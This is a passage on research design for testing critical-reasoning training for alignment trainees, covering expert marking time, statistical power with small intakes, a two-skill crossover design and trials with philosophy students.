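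Marking would also take a lot of expert time. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short position. If 178 people each wrote four objections, one marker would need about 119 hours to rate all 712 at 10 minutes each. A written pre-test would double this. Using the rating task as the pre-test would avoid the extra marking, because a computer can compare the answers with the expert ratings, but the rating task may predict the written outcomes less well.

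### What a small field can do

Few programmes could find 178 suitable people. If a programme split a single intake of 30 in half, it would detect an effect of 0.3 only about one time in five, even with a good pre-test. Pooling six such intakes would be enough if they all used the same training and tests. Programmes would have to agree on these in advance and publish every result, or disappointing results might be left out of the average.

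Another option is to train everyone in one of two skills. Half the trainees might practise noticing words that change their meaning, and the other half spotting mistakes about probability. Both groups would be tested on both skills, so each would serve as the comparison for the other. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.3 from each kind of training takes about 44 people per group instead of 175, and nobody has to sit through a dummy course. The drawback is that this design can detect only gains in specific skills. If both kinds of practice made people better at judging arguments in general, the gains would cancel out and the training would seem to have failed.

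Researchers could also test teaching methods on philosophy students, who are much easier to recruit in large numbers than alignment trainees. A method that didn't help 350 students write better objections probably wouldn't help alignment trainees either. A method that did help would still need a trial with alignment trainees, because philosophy students may lack the technical knowledge to tell which objections to a safety case matter.
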